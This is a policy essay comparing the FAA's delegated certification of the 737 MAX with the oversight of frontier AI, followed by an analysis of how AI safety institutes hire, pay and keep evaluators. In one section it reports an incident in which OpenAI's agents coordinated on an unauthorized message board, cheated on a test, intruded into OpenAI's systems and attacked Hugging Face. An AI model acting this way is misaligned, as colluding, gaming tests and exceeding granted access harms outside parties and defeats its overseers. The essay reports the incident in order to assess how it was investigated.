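In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In January 2019, the FAA asked Boeing detailed questions about MCAS and wrote a report on the answers. FAA managers were still reviewing that report in March, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing another 157 people.

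The official investigations agreed on most of these facts but disagreed about delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff accused Boeing of concealment and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight", and concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a summary of the final report. The inspector general therefore recommended 14 changes to the process, and also found that the members of Boeing's unit were not independent enough. The international panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

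A committee that advised the transportation secretary was more favorable to the FAA. The experts it interviewed thought certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

### Staff, information and pressure

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA's staff shortage may have left too few of its specialists working on the MAX, and found that some engineers in the agency's Seattle office had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft. Only six of the office's engineers were senior. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned that the office put few resources into oversight and that the agency planned to reduce its engineers' role further. Later investigations supported much of this warning, although unions have an interest in more jobs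 for their members.

More engineers would not necessarily have found the flaw, because they would have started with the same documents. After the first crash, the FAA concluded that Boeing's information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked. The agency also failed to share information internally. Its certification engineers had not heard about the redesign, although its test pilots had. Rules about what a company must disclose, and who inside the agency must see it, would have helped more directly than hiring more engineers and cost much less.

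Pressure from managers may explain why some people at Boeing kept quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The rates among all unit members may have been different, but even much lower rates would be a problem because unit members acted for the government.

The FAA's own engineers faced pressure too. The agency's managers overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favor on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to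 an MCAS failure.

Missing information was probably the most direct cause of the FAA's mistake on MCAS. The staff shortage made it harder to notice that information was missing, and pressure discouraged the people who could have supplied it. A larger budget would have solved only the staff shortage.

### The 2020 reforms and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of company units, which restores some of the control it gave up in 2005. The act also allows larger fines for companies that unduly pressure unit members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

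Earlier fines had been too small to matter much to Boeing. In a 2015 settlement, the company paid $12 million to resolve 13 enforcement cases and faced another $24 million in penalties if it broke the terms. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit in the years when most of the violations occurred. Boeing paid $1.21 million in a later settlement over pressure on unit members and lapses in quality control.

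The reforms dealt mainly with aircraft design, but Boeing's next serious failure began in a factory. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place.

In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, found that Boeing had not given factory workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow its procedure for removing parts. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident because its inspections and audits had not made Boeing correct repeated violations of that procedure. Repeated violations are harder for a small staff to miss than a single one, so the FAA needed a better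 way to recognize the pattern as well as enough inspectors to follow it up.

The FAA responded with powers that most AI regulators lack. It grounded similar aircraft and limited MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. It had already taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft after the 2019 crash. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft in alternate weeks.

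Delegation therefore survived both failures, but with closer supervision. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changes to old designs, which had let Boeing and the FAA consider MCAS too narrowly. The other is to set clearer procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training and operations.

### The case for delegation

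Most aviation authorities use delegation, and flying became much safer while they did, so the 737 MAX does not show that delegation is a bad system overall. In 2018 the FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death.

These figures do not show how much delegation contributed, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved. They also leave out the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had certified. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still citing the single American death.

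Replacing delegation at Boeing alone with 1,500 government engineers would cost about $527 million a year, based on IFP's figure of $351,360 a year for each NIST employee. The cost would be lower if members of Boeing's unit spend only part of their time on FAA work. The FAA would also have to find the engineers, and many of those who know Boeing's aircraft well enough already work for Boeing.

Delegation also worked because aviation had other protections. Manufacturers and regulators share detailed standards, many of which foreign authorities also apply, and these give the FAA and a company unit the same basis for judging a design. The standards have gaps, and the international panel warned that complying with every rule does not guarantee that a complex aircraft is safe.

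Manufacturers and airlines must also report many kinds of failure to the FAA, so the agency can learn about a defect before it causes a crash. When a serious accident happens, the NTSB can demand evidence and publish its own conclusions. The manufacturer's engineers often help, but the board decides what to investigate. Because the board has no part in certifying aircraft, it is free to criticize the FAA. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, it blamed Boeing for an incomplete safety assessment and the FAA for failing to notice.

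Finally, regulators can ground an aircraft, and foreign regulators do not have to wait for the FAA. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. The grounding lasted well over a year, which gave Boeing a strong financial reason to fix the software. Most of these protections work only after something has gone wrong, and the MAX was grounded only after two crashes.

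### Which of these protections exist for AI

AI developers decide whether to release a frontier model based mainly on their own tests. This protects the public less than the FAA's delegation does. Members of Boeing's unit act for the FAA, which sets their rules and can withdraw their authority, while a developer's safety testers usually act only for the developer.

| Protection | Aviation | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
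|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Detailed design rules, many of them international | An EU code of practice; developers still choose most of their own tests and limits |
| Mandatory incident reports | Manufacturers and airlines report many kinds of failure | The EU and California require reports of some serious incidents |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB and its foreign counterparts | No equivalent body |
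| Power to ground | The FAA and foreign regulators, used in 2019 and 2024 | The EU can restrict or recall a model but has not done so; the US forced an Anthropic model offline in June 2026 |

AI has new, partial versions of three of these protections. AI reporting rules mainly cover grave harm or serious risks, while aviation also collects reports of minor failures that could become serious later.

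Shared standards may be the hardest to build. An FAA engineer can check an aircraft's behavior near a stall against a written requirement, but AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how much help with a cyber attack makes a model too dangerous to release. If a government delegated testing to developers before settling such questions, the developers would effectively decide what counts as a pass.

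A developer might also give outside testers an early version of a model, then train it further or connect it to new tools before release. Their results would then describe an older system, as Boeing's safety documents did after March 2016. To prevent this, an evaluation body would need a right to hear about important changes and enough time to repeat the affected tests. Paid outside auditors would need the same information.

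A government could adapt the FAA's system by authorizing some of a developer's safety staff to act on the government's behalf. Those employees would then have a legal duty to report problems, and the arrangement would cost much less than hiring an equal number of government testers. But the government would still need enough experts of its own to choose which tests to run itself, approve the company's testers and notice when their reports were incomplete. By the earlier estimate, the US center has about 13 people to build and run tests on a $10 million budget, so it could supervise such a system only thinly.

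### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no public body had the job of investigating AI incidents as the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were carrying out the attack. But the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

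OpenAI then led the investigation itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on a separate study of how the agents behaved.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and that the investigators took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

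The agreement with OpenAI barred the investigators from assessing the company's safeguards, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its planned fixes would work. They looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. If Boeing had set similar terms after the door plug came off, the NTSB could have described what the factory workers did but could not have assessed whether Boeing had supervised them properly.

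The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They could not run the model behind most of the attack because the company had shut it down and restricted access to it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, and one of those models had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the model analyzing a transcript did not make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious. OpenAI could also remove information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

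Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the investigation's value. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call it independent, and that investigators needed the kind of access the NTSB gets. Another reader thought it was still much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points are reasonable. The investigators published embarrassing details that OpenAI might not have chosen to emphasize, but the company decided which questions they could ask. Greenblatt called OpenAI's sharing of transcripts an excellent precedent. The company had no legal duty to share them and could easily have refused.

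A public body that tested only models awaiting release would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Aviation rules apply earlier, since even an experimental aircraft normally needs an FAA certificate before it can fly.

METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A public investigator could do this with a fairly small staff if it had a legal right to the evidence. The Hugging Face study took three people and about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided. The computing alone equals 4% of the US center's annual budget. But METR has documented dozens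 of other incidents at the major AI companies, and ten investigations a year on the same scale would take $4 million of computing, not counting staff.

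## Hiring and keeping people who can evaluate models

A government needs its own specialists whether it tests models itself, supervises a developer's testers or investigates incidents. These specialists can also work for AI companies, which may pay them several times what a public body can.

### What each body can pay

Federal pay law limits what the US center can offer. The top salary on the general scale was $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to IFP. NIST can pay individuals more by classifying their jobs as senior-level or senior scientific posts, which have a separate scale that reached about $226,000 that year. It can also use the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the usual competitive process. IFP expects the center to need these routes for senior researchers and team leaders.

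The UK's AI Security Institute pays researchers a civil service salary plus a technical allowance. According to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the government's normal pay framework for digital and data specialists. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at that level it costs the government about £21,600 a year, instead of about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

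The allowance has made technical staff much more expensive than their colleagues. A DSIT job advert offered a strategy lead at the AI Security Institute £54,415, less than the lowest technical offer. The institute's *Director AISI* advertised the top job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher can earn almost as much as the director.

The European Commission has less room to adjust. It relies heavily on contract agents, whose fixed-term contracts can normally last no more than six years. Adverts for AI Office jobs offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay very little tax, so they keep most of their salary. But rigid pay scales make it hard to raise an offer for one candidate.

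| Employer | Annual pay before tax | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, technical staff: AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 | $87,000–195,000 |
| US government, top of the general scale in Washington, 2025: IFP | $195,200 | $195,200 |
| EU AI Office, recent adverts in 2025: Transformer | Not stated in euros | $55,000–120,000 |
| Leading AI companies, sought-after technical staff: Transformer | Often seven figures | $1 million or more |

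A package of $1 million is about five times the UK institute's maximum pay for technical staff. Such packages usually include company shares, whose value can fall. They also go to people in high demand, so the gap is probably smaller for an ordinary software engineer. The gap is far larger for a few researchers who have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Maximum pay in Britain is nearly identical to the general US pay ceiling, so Britain's special allowance does not explain why its institute has so many more technical staff than the US center. The UK offer compares better with other jobs in London than the US offer does with jobs in San Francisco, but the UK institute's larger budget and easier hiring rules probably matter more.

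### How long it takes to fill a post

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can grant exceptions. The institute asked for one in 2024 because its candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The department also argued that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

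The commission responded with "class approvals", which let the institute fill a limited number of jobs of an agreed type under agreed conditions. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioral interviews, and the commission monitored the results. It then raised the limit and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The one-week figure is for the industry, and the institute may well take longer. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, technical applicants complete one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Even so, the exception removed a delay that more money could not have fixed.

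Hiring for the EU AI Office took several months in 2025, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens and informally tries to balance them across 27 nationalities. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. However, the usual security checks require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten, so a newly arrived specialist can start testing models but may have to wait years to work with the most secret intelligence.

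Two senior posts at the AI Office stayed vacant for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission had not filled the post by autumn 2025. The AI safety unit also had no head at that time. Abate's later appointment seems to have filled the adviser's post.

The office as a whole also grew more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure for 2026 was more than 140. Departures may account for some of the difference, but the office seems to have grown by less than half as much as it planned, and over a longer period.

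The average US federal hire took about 100 days in the early 2020s, and security clearances can add to the wait. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, cut its workforce in 2025 and was trying to rebuild it a year later. By September 2026, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA is far larger than the US center, but both need people who understand cyber attacks and can work with classified information.

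### Who leaves

At least two people left the EU AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer, which relied on public LinkedIn posts and may have missed others. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way, from the UK institute to the EU safety unit. The unit's early recruits also included Simon Möller from Google. The public bodies are partly recruiting from each other, which moves experienced evaluators between them without increasing the total.

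The UK institute's most serious known loss came in June 2026, when its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had joined in April 2024, left with other members of its alignment team. The team studied how to make AI systems behave as intended. Those who left started a nonprofit with researchers from another organisation, Timaeus. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the name Sequent, which the founders later changed to Resolution.

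Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-created the institute, left in August 2024, also after two years in government (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's jobs page had eight listings, including one inviting interest in the post of research director. At least four of the eight were general invitations like this one, so the page is not evidence of many urgent vacancies.

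Despite these departures, the institute's technical staff grew from about 90 in August 2025 to more than 100 by the time DSIT published its annual report for 2025–26, though a body can gain staff overall and still lose the people who are hardest to replace.

ABC News reported in November 2026 that staff had left the US center, but did not say how many. The center has also lost two directors since April. In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies across the government to dismiss many employees who were still in their trial period, usually the first year or two of a federal job, when agencies can dismiss them more easily. NIST let several dozen go. The center was then just over a year old, so many of its recruits were still in that period.

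Cutting the newest employees is quick, but it is especially damaging to an agency's work in a new technical field, because the people who know recent AI systems are likely to be recent hires. The agency also loses the money it just spent recruiting and training them. The cuts may make future candidates wary, even if the agency later has money to hire again.

### The arithmetic of experience

A new employee takes time to learn the tests, the security rules and what officials need from a report. If a body hires at a steady rate, the number of people who have finished training is:

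useful staff = hires per year × (average stay − training time)

with both times in years. Suppose a body hires 20 people a year and each needs six months of training:

| Average stay | Total staff | In training | Useful staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 years | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 years | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Halving the average stay from two years to one cuts total staff by half but useful staff by two-thirds, leaving 10 experienced people instead of 30 to train 10 newcomers. To keep 30 useful people with one-year stays, the body would need to hire 60 people a year.

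Short stays raise costs too. At IFP's estimate of $351,360 a year for each employee, 40 staff cost about $14.1 million a year. That comes to $468,000 for each useful person if staff stay two years, and $703,000 if they stay one.

A body with a fixed number of posts loses somewhat less, provided it can replace everyone who leaves. With 40 posts, it would have 30 useful people if the average stay were two years and 20 if it were one. But the one-year case requires 40 new specialists every year, and each post may stand empty between one person and the next. The share of posts with a useful person in them is then:

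(average stay − training time) ÷ (average stay + time vacant)

By the earlier estimate, a $10 million budget pays for about 13 people to build and run tests at the US center. If each post stood empty for three months between employees and each new hire needed six months of training, the center would average about nine trained testers if employees stayed two years and about five if they stayed one.

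Six months is an assumption. An experienced evaluator from METR might be useful within weeks, while a scientist new to AI might need a year. Training takes about two years for the FDA's food investigators, so anyone who leaves before then has contributed very little. The formula also treats all trained staff as equally useful, which probably understates the loss when someone like Irving leaves.

Hiring rules can also shorten stays. Stuart (2024), then head of the Civil Service Commission, explained in a letter to department heads that an exception to open competition initially lasts up to two years. An evaluator who left when it expired would give the institute about 18 useful months. The commission has a fair reason to limit exceptions, since open competition protects the public against favoritism, but departments that use them to hire quickly also need a way to keep people afterwards.

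### Secure jobs, influence and turnover

Economists normally expect higher pay to keep employees in their jobs longer. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty examined other incentives in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), which presents a mathematical model of how officials become experts.

In the model, an official decides whether to spend effort learning about a policy problem. The knowledge is useful mainly inside government, so other employers will not pay much for it, and the legislature cannot easily reward the effort directly. Some officials, the "slackers", care only about pay and conditions, so they have no reason to make the effort. The "zealots" care about policy, and they will make the effort if they expect to stay long enough to use what they learn and to have some discretion over decisions. A legislature that wants expertise therefore has to give up some control,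 and the experts it gets will hold strong views.

The argument only partly applies to AI evaluation. Much of what an evaluator learns, such as how to get a model's best performance or detect cheating, is valuable to AI companies and nonprofits. People will learn it even in an insecure government job, because it helps them get their next one. Job security and influence matter more for knowledge that has little value outside government, such as classified intelligence about weapons and what the security agencies can do with a test result.

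The UK institute has offered staff influence but not much job security. Its job adverts promise direct contact with the prime minister's office, and its former technology chief, Jade Leung, became vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Many technical staff were hired through temporary exceptions, yet the institute attracted the largest team of the three. Influence seems to have mattered more than a permanent job, at least in recruiting.

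The US center has offered little of either, since it has no statutory basis and its findings seem to have had little influence. Some people told ABC News that closer ties with the White House could give its staff more influence, but those ties could also give political officials more control over the staff's findings. The center's staff still have a strong technical reputation. This is consistent with Gailmard and Patty, because people can bring expertise with them, but it means a government can hire skilled people for a while without offering them a career.

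The EU's AI Office had legal backing but still struggled to recruit in 2025. It could not yet use its main enforcement powers, so its experience is a weak test of whether legal influence attracts specialists. Recruitment since August 2026 would be a better test, although pay, citizenship rules and slow hiring would still reduce the effect of legal influence.

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, uses the career records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at the start of a new president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. The paper also reports some evidence that vacancies at the top encouraged officials just below to stay, because their chances of promotion improved.

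The US center had several of these risk factors. A new administration took over 14 months after the center was created and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and national security. But the study covers a period before governments tested frontier models, and its strongest results concern senior career officials, who often have pensions to protect. A young AI researcher with an offer from a company can leave much more easily and is less likely to wait years for a promotion.

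British turnover follows the political calendar less closely. The institute remained in place when a Labour government replaced a Conservative one in 2024. Irving and his colleagues announced their new organisation in June 2026, a month before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. They said they wanted a large organisation that would pursue several theoretical approaches to AI alignment at once, and that they valued being able to speak out if their research found only obstacles.

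### What special pay can do

Some older agencies have had permission to pay scientists more. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress let the FDA appoint outstanding scientists without the usual competition and pay them up to $400,000, the president's salary. The authority addressed both slow hiring and low pay, as the UK institute later did with its exceptions and allowance.

The special authority did not solve the FDA's staffing problems. In *FDA Workforce* (2022), GAO concluded that the FDA still needed an agency-wide plan to make sure it had the staff to review drugs and medical devices. The authority may well have prevented worse shortages, because it let managers compete for particular people. But an agency also has to know which skills it will lack in a few years and have enough money to use the authority.

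Money would seriously constrain hiring at the US center. If other employment costs rose in proportion to salary, a scientist paid $400,000 would cost about $720,000 a year by IFP's method, and ten would take 72% of a $10 million budget. The true cost would be somewhat lower because some expenses, such as office space, don't rise with salary. Even so, the center could afford only two or three such scientists without giving up much of its testing.

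Britain could probably afford smaller raises for more people. Giving 100 technical staff another £50,000 each would cost £5 million a year before payroll taxes, or about 8% of the institute's £60 million baseline. Each raise would close less than a tenth of the gap between the institute's maximum pay and a $1 million company package. But it might persuade someone to choose the institute over a university or nonprofit, or to stay if they like the work but could not otherwise afford to live in London.

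The FAA's experience suggests that the number of filled posts is a poor measure of success, because few of the engineers who supervised Boeing were senior. New recruits would have reduced the workload, but they would have needed experienced colleagues to train them. A pay rise only for recruits can make this problem worse if they end up earning more than the people who would train them.

Money for retention therefore looks at least as valuable to AI bodies as money for recruitment. In the example with 20 hires a year, extending the average stay from two years to two and a half would add ten useful people, an increase of a third. Achieving the same increase through recruitment would take almost seven extra hires every year, from a small pool of candidates whom companies and other governments are also trying to hire.

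### Do mission and early access make up for low pay?

The UK institute has hired well despite low pay. According to The New York Times, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and now leads its red team, which tries to break models' safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) also credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries.

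Irving explained his move in more detail in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought market pressure pushed AI companies to put speed ahead of caution, and that governments could help them coordinate. He was also uneasy that safety work inside a company helps the company develop AI faster. Technical work close to policy had even fewer senior researchers than the rest of AI safety, so he expected to make more difference in government. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

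This is a recruitment essay, so it leaves out the people who declined. But the reasons it gives are specific, and Irving acted on them by leaving DeepMind. Government can also offer access to unreleased models and enough computing to study them, which most universities cannot. Staff can publish some of their research and do not have to build a product.

The same motives can also lead people to leave. Irving left for Resolution, a nonprofit that he and his colleagues thought would do more for AI safety. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million, more than the institute's annual baseline budget. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own hiring may add to the shortage. People who care mainly about the mission will compare government jobs with others that serve it, some of which now offer better pay and fewer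 rules.

The work can also wear people down. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental strain, according to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. Dedicated people may be more vulnerable because they are the most likely to worry about what they find. Having more colleagues would probably help them more than higher salaries would.

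Early access to models is less secure than job adverts suggest. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. An interruption that short is unlikely to have driven anyone away. If a longer one left evaluators working on models that were already public, the institute would lose one of its main advantages over universities while still paying far less than companies.

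## Borrowing staff from industry

A public body that cannot match a company's pay can try to borrow one of the company's employees. The borrowed employee, or secondee, works for the government for a fixed time while still employed or paid by the company, and usually expects to work there again. Simon Möller is not a secondee because he left Google to join the EU safety unit, though he may still feel loyal to his old colleagues.

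### Who can lend staff, and on what terms

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, the oldest American route for borrowing staff, lets federal agencies borrow from state, local and tribal governments and from universities, but not from ordinary companies. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds federally funded research centers and some nonprofits, mainly those that advise or do research for governments. An AI developer does not qualify, but a nonprofit evaluator might if an agency certified it first.

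These secondees must follow many of the same conflict-of-interest laws as federal employees. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), they may not work on a matter in which their home organization has a financial interest. They can lead a project but cannot rate other employees' performance. OPM also tells agencies not to offer them permanent jobs, so the US center could not use an assignment to try out a recruit.

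The European Commission has a similar restriction. Under a 2008 Commission decision, its seconded national experts normally come from public administrations or international organizations. The Commission can make exceptions for universities and nonprofit research bodies, but not for ordinary companies. The experts must act only in the EU's interest and stay out of matters in which they have a personal interest.

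Most people who enter government through federal fellowships have no employer to return to. The US Digital Corps places early-career technologists in agencies for two years and graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Fellows are federal employees under ordinary ethics rules, so the main concern is where they want to work next. A House bill would help federal technology fellows move into permanent jobs faster (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

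The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the American programme that borrows staff directly from AI companies. OPM named 29 initial partners, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and later added nine more, including Scale AI. Neither list includes Anthropic. The companies nominate employees, who take one or two years of unpaid leave and receive a government salary.

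Stock compensation was the main obstacle to borrowing staff from technology companies. These companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which vest (become shares) in installments while the employee stays. People who resign usually lose the remaining installments (Nextgov, *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). A criminal statute also bars federal employees from taking outside pay for government work, and it was unclear whether shares that vested during government service would count.

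The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that the shares could generally keep vesting, because the employee had earned them before joining the government. Under its conditions, a company should make any discretionary share awards before it decides whom to nominate, and should not give staff on government leave better benefits than staff on comparable leave. The department did not settle the question for employees at start-ups, whose share plans vary more.

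The department also assumed that borrowed staff would stay out of every matter affecting their own company and would not make policy. In its example, a large company with a varied business lent someone to an agency that was just one of its customers. The US center, by contrast, is a small body that deals constantly with a few developers. The department suggested that a company with an unusually close relationship to an agency might avoid lending staff there, though it did not think the law required this.

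British government departments can borrow staff directly from companies, normally for up to two years without an open competition. These secondees must declare their interests and follow civil service conduct rules. The Business Appointment Rules, which can delay or restrict an official's next job, have traditionally exempted secondees who return to their original employer and stay there for two years. The exemption makes secondments practical, but it also lets secondees return without a waiting period to the companies that could benefit most from what they learned.

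Japan has gone furthest in building an AI institute around secondments. The Japan AI Safety Institute's hiring and secondment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), describes full-time secondment as the basic arrangement for outside staff. Secondees return to their company once a month to report and to collect information about its needs. The institute promises companies that lend staff recent information, within the limits of confidentiality, and a chance to propose work for it. These companies may bid for the institute's contracts, except on projects their secondees worked on.

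| Route | Who pays | Usual length | Return to lender | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US assignments under the 1970 act: OPM | The agency pays all, some or none of the cost | Up to 2 years, plus 2 more | The agreement should guarantee it | Rarely an issue, as lenders are not ordinary companies |
| US Digital Corps | The agency | 2 years | No lender | Ordinary federal rules |
| Tech Force staff on company leave: Justice Department | The agency pays a salary | 1–2 years | They remain company employees | Earlier awards keep vesting |
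| UK secondments | The department and the lender agree | Normally up to 2 years | They remain the lender's employees | Declared and handled case by case |
| EU seconded national experts | The lender pays the salary, the Commission pays allowances | 6 months to 2 years, extendable to 4 | They remain the lender's employees | Rarely an issue, as lenders are not ordinary companies |
| Japan's institute: Japan AI Safety Institute | The host agency pays its standard salary to the lender | Not stated | Staff can return to the lender | Not stated |

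### How much the AI bodies depend on secondees

None of the three main AI bodies publishes how many secondees it has from industry. The available evidence suggests they depend heavily on former company employees and very little on current ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses secondees, as shown by a job advert stating that their benefits may differ from those of direct employees. But the well-known industry figures in its leadership had left their companies. Jade Leung had led a team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute can also afford its own technical staff. Paying 100 people the maximum of £145,000 would cost £14.5 million before pensions and other costs, less than a quarter of its annual budget.

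The EU safety unit's known early staff were also hired rather than seconded. Besides Möller and Grosse-Holz, Transformer named a researcher from Oxford and the RAND research organization. The EU bans secondees from companies, so the unit is unlikely to rely on undisclosed industry staff, although national governments may have lent it some experts.

The US center is harder to judge. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) estimated that the US center had about 60 staff. At IFP's estimate of roughly $350,000 a year per employee, even a $15 million budget would pay for only about 43, and fewer after computing and contracts. If the Japanese estimate is right, other organizations may be paying some of the center's staff, or its costs may be lower than IFP assumed. Any borrowed staff could come from other agencies, universities or nonprofits. IFP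 suggested temporarily adding staff through the 1970 act and unreimbursed loans from other agencies, but called such measures "piecemeal" and too small for even a limited center.

Tech Force could change this, because the Commerce Department, which houses the US center, is one of its hosts. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the programme had about 500 engineers by November 2026, roughly half its initial goal. Many participants are early-career recruits, and about 30 companies agreed to supply managers, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), so the 500 is not a count of company secondees. NOTUS asked the companies about their part for *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’*, but they offered few details. No public evidence shows that any of their employees test models at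 the center.

Japan's institute depends more on people with other jobs, though it has not published a count of secondees. It had 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full time. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). This is a smaller conflict of interest than a similar post at OpenAI would be, because an insurer buys AI and does not compete with frontier developers. The government plans to roughly double the institute's staff, which will show whether it can hire more people directly. The institute has blamed its difficulties partly on limits to civil service pay.

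### Why borrow, and what can go wrong

Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), argued for borrowing staff from industry in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026). Less than 2% of American workers have federal jobs, and he thinks the government is wrong to make people choose between a public career and a private one. He says forfeiting shares would be "unworkable" for most of the people he wants to recruit.

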